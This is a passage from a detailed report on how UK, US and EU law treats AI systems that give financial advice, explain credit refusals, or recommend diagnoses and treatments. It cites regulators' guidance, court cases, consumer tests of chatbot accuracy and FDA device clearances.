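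In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (August 2026), the lawyer Gareth Fatchett argued that the FCA's answer "deserves serious scrutiny". The legislation gives his argument some support. Since 2018, what most authorised firms say about investments has counted as regulated advice only if it includes a personal recommendation. Parliament kept an older, wider definition for unauthorised companies, which covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment even if the adviser knows nothing about the customer. Read literally, these rules make it easier for a chatbot provider than for a pension company to stray into regulated advice.

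The provider could point out that general remarks about saving or shares concern no particular investment, and that plain facts are not advice. It could also argue that its business is supplying a general tool, whatever people ask. But a personal pension is a particular investment, and a reply that urged the man to cash his in would go beyond plain facts. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Mills himself accepted that personal recommendations from a chatbot could blur the boundary, and that continuous, adaptive ones might start to look like regulated advice.

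Some laws still apply to a chatbot's provider. A company may promote investments in the course of business only if it is authorised, an authorised firm has approved the promotion, or an exemption applies, so a provider that took money to steer users towards a particular fund would run a serious risk of breaking this rule. Consumer law bans misleading commercial practices, but it is unclear whether an honest mistake about pension tax counts as one. Mills cites the view of the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, that how well consumer legislation protects against AI harms depends on context and may need further scrutiny.

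### How many people ask, and how good the answers are

Lloyds Bank found in 2025 that 56% of adults had used AI for money matters in the past year. The bank estimates that this is more than 28 million people, according to Raconteur. The figure includes anyone who asked about a household budget once, and fewer people depend on the answers. In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 adults by Which?, a British consumer organisation, 17% said they relied on AI for financial advice.

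Many consumers misunderstand their legal position. An FCA survey in July 2026, reported by EconoTimes, covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. It found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a separate survey in April, the FCA's researchers asked 5,026 consumers about a person who gets advice about investment options from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% correctly said that this person had no formal route to recourse.

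Which? has tested AI answers to money questions twice. In September 2025 its researchers asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. They asked from a British location and used a clean browser each time. Experts, including staff from the Which? money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether the tool told people to seek professional help. Which? published the results in November.

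Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that researchers put a deliberate mistake in one question, which asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the extra £5,000.

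A newer Which? test, published after the Mills Review, covers only money. Researchers asked the free versions of five tools 15 common questions on topics such as pensions, debt, tax and mortgages, and marked each answer out of 100.

| Tool | 2025: overall, 40 questions on four subjects | 2026: overall, 15 money questions | 2026: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
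| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

The percentages are marks given by experts, so an accuracy score of 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were false. The questions were different in 2026, so that year's lower totals do not show that the tools got worse.

The tools did well on questions with a settled answer that is easy to find online, such as how equity release works or how much the state pension is worth. They did badly where the answer changes over time or depends on the country. ChatGPT named a product that did not exist when asked for the best savings rates. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. ChatGPT sent a user with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists.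 Several tools gave American information in response to a travel insurance question that did not mention Britain. The man in Leeds could get this kind of wrong answer because his question depends on current British tax bands.

Google fairly objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said its own tests with the search tool switched on gave different results. The free versions that Which? used are also weaker than the best models now on sale. For deciding what to regulate, a more serious limitation is that neither test put the same questions to a bank's chatbot or a human adviser, so the scores cannot show how much the FCA's rules improve accuracy.

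### Whether a chatbot could pass as a publisher

American law exempts publishers from the duties of investment advisers, and a chatbot provider might hope for the same treatment. The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after criminal convictions, but kept selling newsletters about shares and gold. The SEC sued to stop him. The Supreme Court held that he did not need to register, because the Investment Advisers Act excludes the publisher of a bona fide newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

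The Court relied on several features of the newsletters. Lowe offered them to the general public, with the same text for every subscriber, and did not advise anyone on a particular portfolio. They contained genuine commentary, with no sign that he was touting shares for his own gain. He advertised them as twice-monthly but published them irregularly. The Court still treated their circulation as regular because he did not time them to particular market events.

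A chatbot that explains what a bond is to anyone who asks somewhat resembles Lowe's newsletter, but the resemblance ends once it takes account of a user's age, salary and £60,000 pot. The model writes that answer for one reader on request, so it has no general circulation, and the Court's reasoning applied only while communications stayed "entirely impersonal". In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal court in Illinois declined to dismiss a case against a man who sold share tips online as "Tokyo Joe". The SEC alleged that he had also advised subscribers individually, by email and in a chat room. A provider that tailors its answers would have trouble distinguishing its own case from *Park*.

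Without the exclusion, the provider would still have to be in the business of advising people about securities for compensation to count as an adviser. A monthly subscription might well count as compensation. A free service is a harder case, and no court seems to have ruled on either.

Britain has its own exclusion for newspapers, other periodicals and services of regularly updated news or information. It applies only if the principal purpose of the publication or service as a whole is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to buy and sell. A general-purpose chatbot, used mostly for homework and emails, meets that condition more easily than it meets the American one. It is much less clear that answers written on demand for one person are a service of "regularly updated" information.

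### What the FCA has done since the Review

Mills found the perimeter "broadly sound", because it depends on what a firm does, whatever technology the firm uses. He saw pressure on it mainly where general-purpose tools outside it influence people's decisions. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) notes that he did not recommend extending the perimeter now. He asked the FCA to review the scale and effect of these tools within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The study would look at how people use chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation. The FCA could then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter or leave things as they are.

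The FCA does not appear to have published such a study by early December 2026. Hughes (2026) reported on 2 September, in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, that members of the House of Lords had pressed the FCA on whether to bring ChatGPT inside the regulatory perimeter. Eight days later the FCA was still only considering a review, according to Hughes (2026), in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*.

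On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that the regulator was taking up six of Mills's seven recommendations in its existing work. "Our answer is not simply to expand our remit", she said, but to make the existing boundary clear (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA*, 2026). She asked providers of general-purpose tools for clear and consistent disclaimers on financial answers, but set no deadline.

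On the same day, the FCA published the good-practice examples that firms had been waiting for, in *AI in financial services* (2026). They are drawn from the FCA's supervision and from its schemes for testing AI with firms, and include checking results across different groups of customers and making named people responsible for a system. The examples add no new requirements and are for firms that the FCA already regulates. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which followed on 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well, if they want to offer AI agents in financial services.

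### Fairness to firms against help for consumers

Regulated firms have a reasonable complaint that chatbots can give the same customer a more personal answer without meeting the same requirements. A pension company must test its assistant, keep to group suggestions or pay for full advice, and answer to the ombudsman. Mills worries that the imbalance will grow as chatbot providers start to earn money from referrals and paid placement. In one early sign of this, when Which? asked how to sell a home quickly, Copilot displayed a sponsored link to a company that promised to buy for cash, which can mean a lower price than on the open market.

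The argument against regulating chatbots starts with the 91% of people who do not get regulated advice. For most of them, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a relative or no help at all. Mills estimates that people in Britain keep £300 billion of savings in low-interest accounts, and even a mediocre chatbot can tell someone to look for a better rate. If providers had a financial adviser's duties for every answer about a pension, they might well block such questions from British users. That would mostly hurt people who cannot afford an adviser.

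That argument is strongest for explanations and for decisions that are easy to reverse. A saver who picks a poor account can move her money next month, but a man who has emptied his pension usually cannot undo the tax bill. Disclaimers would not help him much either, because they might correct the false belief that the FCA regulates the answer but would not add the missing information about the 40% tax band.

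Parliament could extend the perimeter more narrowly, for instance to personal recommendations about pensions or to answers that earn the provider a commission. Mills points to the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. This would be a much smaller step than a general duty of truthfulness. He also suggests that if AI models become more capable and make fewer errors, the FCA could loosen the rules on targeted support so that regulated firms can tailor their answers to individuals. The man in Leeds could then get a personal answer from his pension company's assistant and still be able to complain to an ombudsman.

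## Reasons given for refusing credit

American credit law comes closer to a literal duty of truth than the rules on financial advice do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against lending discrimination, requires a lender that refuses a loan to tell the applicant the real reasons. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens one customer's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or explain how to get them.

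The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. The lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes official interpretations of it. One of these, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to list it, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

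A lender could have a language model draft these notices. If the model were given only the application form, it might produce a plausible reason such as low income, and the notice would be wrong unless low income was a principal reason. Good intentions would not excuse the lender, although Regulation B forgives an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error, but only if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. The lender must also correct the notice once it discovers the mistake.

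### Two accurate notices for one refusal

Suppose a woman applies for a $12,000 car loan. The lender's model awards up to 45 points for her payment record, up to 35 for her debt relative to her income and up to 20 for time in her current job. She scores 50, below the pass mark of 60, so the lender refuses the loan.

To choose the reasons, the lender has to compare the refused applicant's points on each factor with an average. The CFPB's interpretations approve two averages, one for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and one for all applicants. With either, the main reason is the factor on which the refused applicant falls furthest below the average.

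| Input | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 24 | 4 | 34 | 14 |
| Debt relative to income | 18 | 26 | 8 | 27 | 9 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 11 | None | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | | 75 | |

Her main problem is debt when she is compared with people who only just passed, but it is her payment record when she is compared with everyone. The methods give different reasons because people who only just pass tend to have poor payment records too, so hers does not stand out among them.

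Both notices would be legally accurate. The lender scored both factors, and she could have gained the 10 points she lacked from either. A notice that gave her time in the job as the reason would be wrong under both methods, and even a perfect score there would have added only 8 points. The lender would do best to list both debt and payment record, because it may not leave out a principal reason. The interpretations set no fixed number of reasons but advise that more than four are unlikely to help.

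The order still matters to her. She might pay down a credit card within months, whereas a poor payment record takes years to repair.

### A true reason drawn from a false record

A notice can also be accurate when the lender relied on a false record. Suppose the woman's payment record includes a missed payment by a stranger with a similar name. The lender used that record, so "payment record" is a true reason for the refusal. The mistake is in her credit file, which a credit bureau compiled from information that lenders and others supplied.

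The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs credit files. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes its requirement that a company preparing credit reports "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of what it reports about a person. The company must therefore have reasonable procedures aimed at accuracy, but it doesn't have to guarantee that every report is accurate. To win damages, a person would generally have to show that the entry was inaccurate, that the credit bureau's procedures were unreasonable and that they suffered harm as a result.

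When Austin Fraase was seeking a full-time job with Fargo Parks in North Dakota, a background-check company called Advantage reported a speeding ticket that belonged to his twin brother. It reported the ticket again in a further check for the same employer. According to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency’s reliance on court website* (2026), the company had searched the state courts' website using Fraase's full name and date of birth, and the search returned his brother's conviction. Fraase sued, and on 25 June 2026 the appeals court ruled for Advantage because its procedures were reasonable. Foley & Lardner's *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely* quotes the court's statement that the Act "is not a strict liability statute".

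The Eighth Circuit recounts that Fraase explained the ticket at his interview and got the job, so he was not badly harmed. But the court did not rely on this, and its reasoning would also protect a company whose equally careful search kept someone from getting a job. The same provision covers credit files.

Fraase had also never disputed the report. When a consumer does dispute an entry, the company has to reinvestigate, although Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) point out that the test is again reasonableness. An accurate refusal notice is most useful in such disputes, because if the woman learns from it that her payment record counted against her, she knows which part of her file to check.

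A lender that relies on a credit score when refusing credit must also tell the applicant the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score but not necessarily the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA's requirement to give reasons for the refusal.

### Models that lenders cannot easily explain

The car lender's model is easy to interpret because it assigns points to each input separately. A machine-learning model may combine inputs so that they have no separate scores.

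Suppose a model starts every applicant at 70, again with a pass mark of 60. It deducts 8 points for a missed payment and 12 for high debt combined with a new job, but nothing for either alone. An applicant with all three scores 50.

One common way to explain the result is to change each input in turn and see how far the score moves. Removing either the high debt or the new job alone would raise his score to 62, and he would pass. Removing the missed payment would raise it only to 58. Debt and the new job are therefore the main reasons by this method, at 12 points each. Another common method, Shapley values, divides the effect of a combination among the inputs that produced it. Debt and the new job then get 6 points each, and the missed payment becomes the main reason with 8, although he would still have failed without it.

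The CFPB's two approved comparisons assume that each factor has its own score, so they do not settle this. A notice listing all three factors would be safe. One that gave only the missed payment would be hard to defend, since it would omit the combination that led the lender to refuse him. With three inputs, anyone can check this by hand, but a lender whose model has a thousand inputs must use software to estimate what each contributed.

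The CFPB addressed such models in two guidance circulars. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (May 2022), it rejected the defence that a model is too complicated to understand. It reads the law as barring lenders from using a complex algorithm if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Explanation methods applied after a decision only approximate the model, and a lender that uses them must be able to validate the approximation, which the CFPB warned may be impossible for some models.

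The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) covers lenders' use of the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. A lender whose model used an unusual factor might tick whichever box came closest. The CFPB told lenders to add the real reason instead. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, and "purchasing history" would be too vague.

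The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes car lenders whose models in some cases used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not validated that their methods for choosing reasons gave accurate results, and CFPB examiners told them to do so. The CFPB did not name the lenders or report how many notices were wrong.

### What still binds after the 2025 withdrawal

The CFPB's list *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. In the Federal Register (2025), its acting director, Russell Vought, gave three reasons: the agency now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. Vought wrote that many of the agency's guidance documents had misread the law,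 but he did not single out these two. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

The legal duty did not change. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an American advocacy group, noted that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations remained in force, and that courts could still consider the CFPB's earlier reasoning. Most of what the circulars required came from those texts. The rule against ticking the closest box, for instance, is in the official commentary on the sample forms. A lender that follows an official interpretation in good faith has a defence under the ECOA, so lenders can still safely use the two approved comparisons.

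The circulars had added the explicit warning about approximate explanations and the examples about profession and shopping. A lender could now argue that nothing in Regulation B expressly requires it to validate its explanation software. But it would still be liable for giving inaccurate reasons, and it could hardly claim the exception for inadvertent errors if it had never tested the software.

The CFPB may have repeated this guidance in 2026. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a "Circular 2026-03", dated 5 May 2026, with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. The two numbers are so similar that "2026-03" may be a mistaken reference to the 2022 circular.

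In April 2026 the CFPB rewrote parts of Regulation B but left the section on refusal notices unchanged, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under the new version, which took effect on 21 July, the ECOA no longer covers neutral practices that harm a protected group, such as people of one race, more than others, unless the lender intended the effect. A lawsuit seeks to overturn the change. In August, NCLC (2026) told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that the duty to explain a refusal already covers decisions made with AI.

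Enforcement is less certain than the rule. Other federal agencies and the states can act where the CFPB does not, and an applicant can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. But she sees only the notice. To prove that its reasons were false, she would need the lender's records, and she may have no cause to suspect anything until she gets them.

### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, two months after the withdrawal, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced that Earnest Operations, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) includes a claim that inaccurate notices had kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness.

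The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement itself, describes how Earnest chose the reasons it gave. Employees who declined an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the company's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school and its former students' loan default rate. According to the attorney general, employees who could not find the real reason picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, with no insight into the lending model.

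Earnest denied these allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement also covered claims of racial disparities and of automatic refusals for applicants without at least a green card, so there is no way to tell how much of the $2.5 million was for the notices. But the attorney general treated inaccurate reasons as a breach of state consumer law as well as of the ECOA, which gives a state a way to act even if federal regulators lose interest. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, Campbell and 20 other attorneys general cited the case as an example of holding lenders accountable for algorithmic decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026).

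The drop-down menu would have produced false reasons even with a simple model. The problem described in the 2022 circular affected only the employees who had to guess why a model had made its decision. The settlement addresses both problems by requiring Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending decisions, and to be able to validate each reason on every notice. Earnest must also keep records of its algorithmic decisions for four years.

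Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons but lets them decide how to produce those reasons, so it does not require an interpretable model. A lender may still have to give up a model that predicts defaults slightly better if nobody can explain it, which could hurt some applicants whom that model would have approved. The duty is still practical for credit because the lender knows which inputs the model received and can run it again with one of them changed. (European Union law separately classes AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk.) A chatbot's answer to an open question has no comparable list of scored factors, so checking whether the chatbot's account of its own reasons is accurate would be much harder.

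## Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment

Unlike a lender's reasons for refusing a loan, a diagnosis may take weeks to prove right or wrong, so American medical device law regulates error rates. The maker of diagnostic software generally has to show that it is accurate enough for its purpose before selling it, and one wrong result from a device that performs as promised is not a breach. These rules apply only to software that counts as a device, and in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on some borderline products.

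### How intended use makes software a device

The statutory definition of a device, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, covers anything "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. Whether software is a device depends on the purpose its maker intends, so a spreadsheet program does not become a device when a doctor uses it to work out a dose. But a company that sold a ready-made spreadsheet for calculating insulin doses would be selling a device.

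A company that sells a device without the FDA permission it needs breaks the law even if every answer the device gives is correct. The FDA can send a warning letter or ask a court to stop the sales. Patients cannot sue under the device statute, so someone harmed by a wrong answer would have to sue under state negligence or product liability law.

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers decision support software for health professionals if it meets four statutory criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction.

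### The four criteria applied to a language model

Suppose a doctor sees a 54-year-old woman with a cough and a fever. A language model in the clinic's records system reads the doctor's notes and writes that she probably has pneumonia and should take amoxicillin. The software is exempt from device regulation only if it meets all four criteria.

Under the first criterion, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body. The assistant can read the radiologist's written report on the woman's chest X-ray, but not the X-ray itself. It also cannot analyse a phone photograph of a rash, because the FDA treats any image as medical once software analyses it for a medical purpose. It can use a single blood sugar result from a laboratory, but not the stream of readings from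 a continuous glucose monitor, which counts as a pattern.

The second criterion allows the software to use medical information about the patient, such as symptoms, certain test results and discharge summaries, and other medical information, such as practice guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The FDA expects the latter to be independently verified as accurate and reliable, with nothing material left out. A language model that answers from its training text would have difficulty meeting that standard, because the text mixes medical journals with much else from the web. The maker would have a better case if the assistant looked up the current pneumonia guideline and worked from that.

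Third, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, such as "consider amoxicillin or doxycycline". It considers a single specific recommendation, such as "take amoxicillin", to direct the doctor's judgement rather than support it, so software that gives only one diagnosis or treatment fails this criterion.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The doctor must be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, and summarise the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also flag missing information. If the woman's record does not show whether she is allergic to penicillin,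 the doctor needs to know that before prescribing amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

One of the FDA's examples shows how much detail it wants from software makers. A program lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker discloses that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and summarizes the program's performance. The program still counts as a medical device because the doctor cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation. Few companies that build on a general-purpose model could answer such questions about the model's training.

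A language model can give reasons for choosing amoxicillin, but as with the explanation software that lenders use, those reasons may not describe what produced the answer. The maker could reply that the doctor can check the recommendation against the guideline it cites, and that the statute requires only a chance to review the recommendation's basis. The guidance does not settle this question.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however well it explains its advice, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to read the explanation. A sepsis alert is therefore a device even if the software uses only written records. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. A doctor in a hurry is more likely to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because no alert appeared.

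### Single recommendations since January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance also treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Their objection is reasonable for single answers, since the Act refers to "recommendations" and sets no minimum number of options. The fourth criterion also already addresses the FDA's concern about over-reliance.

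In 2026 the FDA kept its interpretation but stopped acting on it in some cases. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The software remains a device, and the FDA could withdraw this assurance by revising the guidance again, perhaps at short notice. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the January changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The policy also would not prevent a patient from suing for negligence in a state court.

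The FDA gives pairs of examples to show where the policy stops. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two of its officials, the pairs include:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
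| Recommends one approved antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a summary, with a specific diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Chooses one for acute back pain after an injury |

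The second example closely resembles the pneumonia assistant, but it is unclear how the condition about a single appropriate option applies to a program that answers questions about many patients. American guidelines list both amoxicillin and doxycycline for an otherwise healthy adult with pneumonia who does not need hospital care, so an assistant that named only amoxicillin would seem to fall outside the policy. If the woman were allergic to penicillin, doxycycline might be the only appropriate choice, and the same assistant could name it alone. The safest design would list every appropriate option and give a single answer only when the others are unsuitable, which requires the model to be right about the medicine.

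European Union law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if one could cause death or irreversible harm. The pneumonia assistant would therefore need outside assessment whether it named one drug or five. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would make the class depend more on how serious the patient's situation is and let more software into class I, where makers mostly certify their own products. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the changes.

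### Testing the accuracy of a device

The FDA asks for evidence suited to each device's purpose and risk, rather than applying a single accuracy figure to all devices. A maker can seek 510(k) clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category of device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

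The FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, through the De Novo route in April 2018. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List* describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. The software, which is not a language model, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a specialist reading the images.

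Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the system's main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff operated the camera after brief training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images, and an independent reading centre graded these to establish who had the disease. Of the 819 people whose results were complete enough to analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

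The researchers had set their targets in advance, so the company could not choose a flattering standard once it knew the results. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software catches, had to exceed 85% and came out at 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5% and came out at 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

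Neither rate shows how far a patient should trust a positive result, because that also depends on how common the disease is. If 1,000 people take the test and 10% have the disease, the expected results are:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Negative result | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 87 of the 171 positive results, or about 51%, are correct. About 98% of the people who get a negative result are free of the disease. In the trial, about 24% of the people analysed had the disease, and at that prevalence the same error rates would make about 75% of positive results correct.

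A test can be worth using even if half of its positive results are false. A positive result from IDx-DR sends the patient to an eye specialist, so a false positive leads to an unnecessary appointment, while a missed case could lead to some loss of sight. The same error rate would be unacceptable if a positive result led straight to surgery.

The trial measured agreement with expert graders and did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them lost their sight. Leaving out patient outcomes is common. *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (epocrates, 2026), which summarises a journal article on almost 1,400 authorised AI devices, reports that makers had validated nearly all of them only on accuracy or other proxies for patient benefit.

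### Why most consumer chatbots remain unregulated

The exemption for decision support covers only software for health professionals. The FDA states in the guidance that software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, even if it lists several options and explains each one. This makes sense given the fourth criterion, because most patients could not judge the basis of a recommendation. So the woman with a cough might get the same sentence about amoxicillin from an exempt product at the clinic and a regulated one at home.

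The FDA regulates few of the chatbots that people consult at home, because providers of general-purpose chatbots can deny that their products have a medical purpose. Under older policies, the FDA also does not enforce its requirements for some low-risk patient software that does count as a device.

The 2016 Act also excludes from device rules software that is intended only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, as Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains. The FDA revised its policy on low-risk wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026), on the same day as the decision support guidance. The policy accepts claims about maintaining a healthy weight, relaxing or managing stress, and Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) also lists claims about improving the flow of "qi". A company can therefore sell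 a chatbot for managing stress without FDA review, but would need to consider device rules if it sold the same chatbot to treat an anxiety disorder. A user of the stress chatbot may still describe chest pain to it, and the reply will then concern a possible disease.

A disclaimer that a chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment is evidence of its maker's intent, but the FDA can disregard it if the product's marketing or design suggests otherwise. For example, a company that advertises an app as a skin cancer checker is unlikely to avoid regulation by adding a disclaimer in small print.

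ChatGPT Health is harder to classify. OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026, the day after the new guidance, and said that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the company designed it partly to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and it does not turn away people with urgent symptoms. Advice on whether to see a doctor tonight or next week is hard to separate from assessing disease. The FDA could argue that this function shows a medical purpose, while OpenAI could answer that the product sends people to a doctor instead of diagnosing them.

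### The first cleared device with a language model

In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. However, UpDoc had announced FDA clearance on 25 June 2026 for what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

The FDA cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, according to its database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*. Adults with type 2 diabetes use it on prescription to adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for changing the dose, so the software has much less freedom than the prescribing services that Utah has approved. Patients report their readings by voice, text or a connected meter, and the software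 works out the next dose under the doctor's plan. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

The FDA's published review, *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, never mentions a language model, which may explain the conflicting reports. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) adds that the June announcement might refer to a later clearance not yet in the public database. If the announcement refers to the December clearance, the FDA has authorised a device that contains a language model, but not one in which the model selects the treatment.

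A 510(k) clearance can require much less evidence than the IDx-DR trial produced. In this review, the entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable". The FDA relied on the product's similarity to an older insulin calculator, the d-Nav System, together with software documentation and usability tests with patients and clinicians. UpDoc may make certain future changes without a new application, but they must preserve the fixed dosing logic, and readings imported from a new source must exactly match those entered by hand.

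The conversation is harder to hold to such a standard. If a patient says her blood sugar is 115 and the model records 150, even a flawless calculation will use the wrong number. Innolitics says the model is unlikely to invent a dose, and that the main risk of the design is that the model could pass the wrong facts to the algorithm that sets one. The public review does not report how often that happens.

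In March 2026 the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, which uses a generative model to interpret scans and draft reports, according to *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026). The designation gives the maker closer contact with the FDA during development but does not permit it to sell the product.

### Good answers from the model, poor decisions by users

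One in six American adults asked chatbots for health information at least monthly, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The paper's randomised study, led from Oxford, tested whether help from chatbots improves people's decisions.

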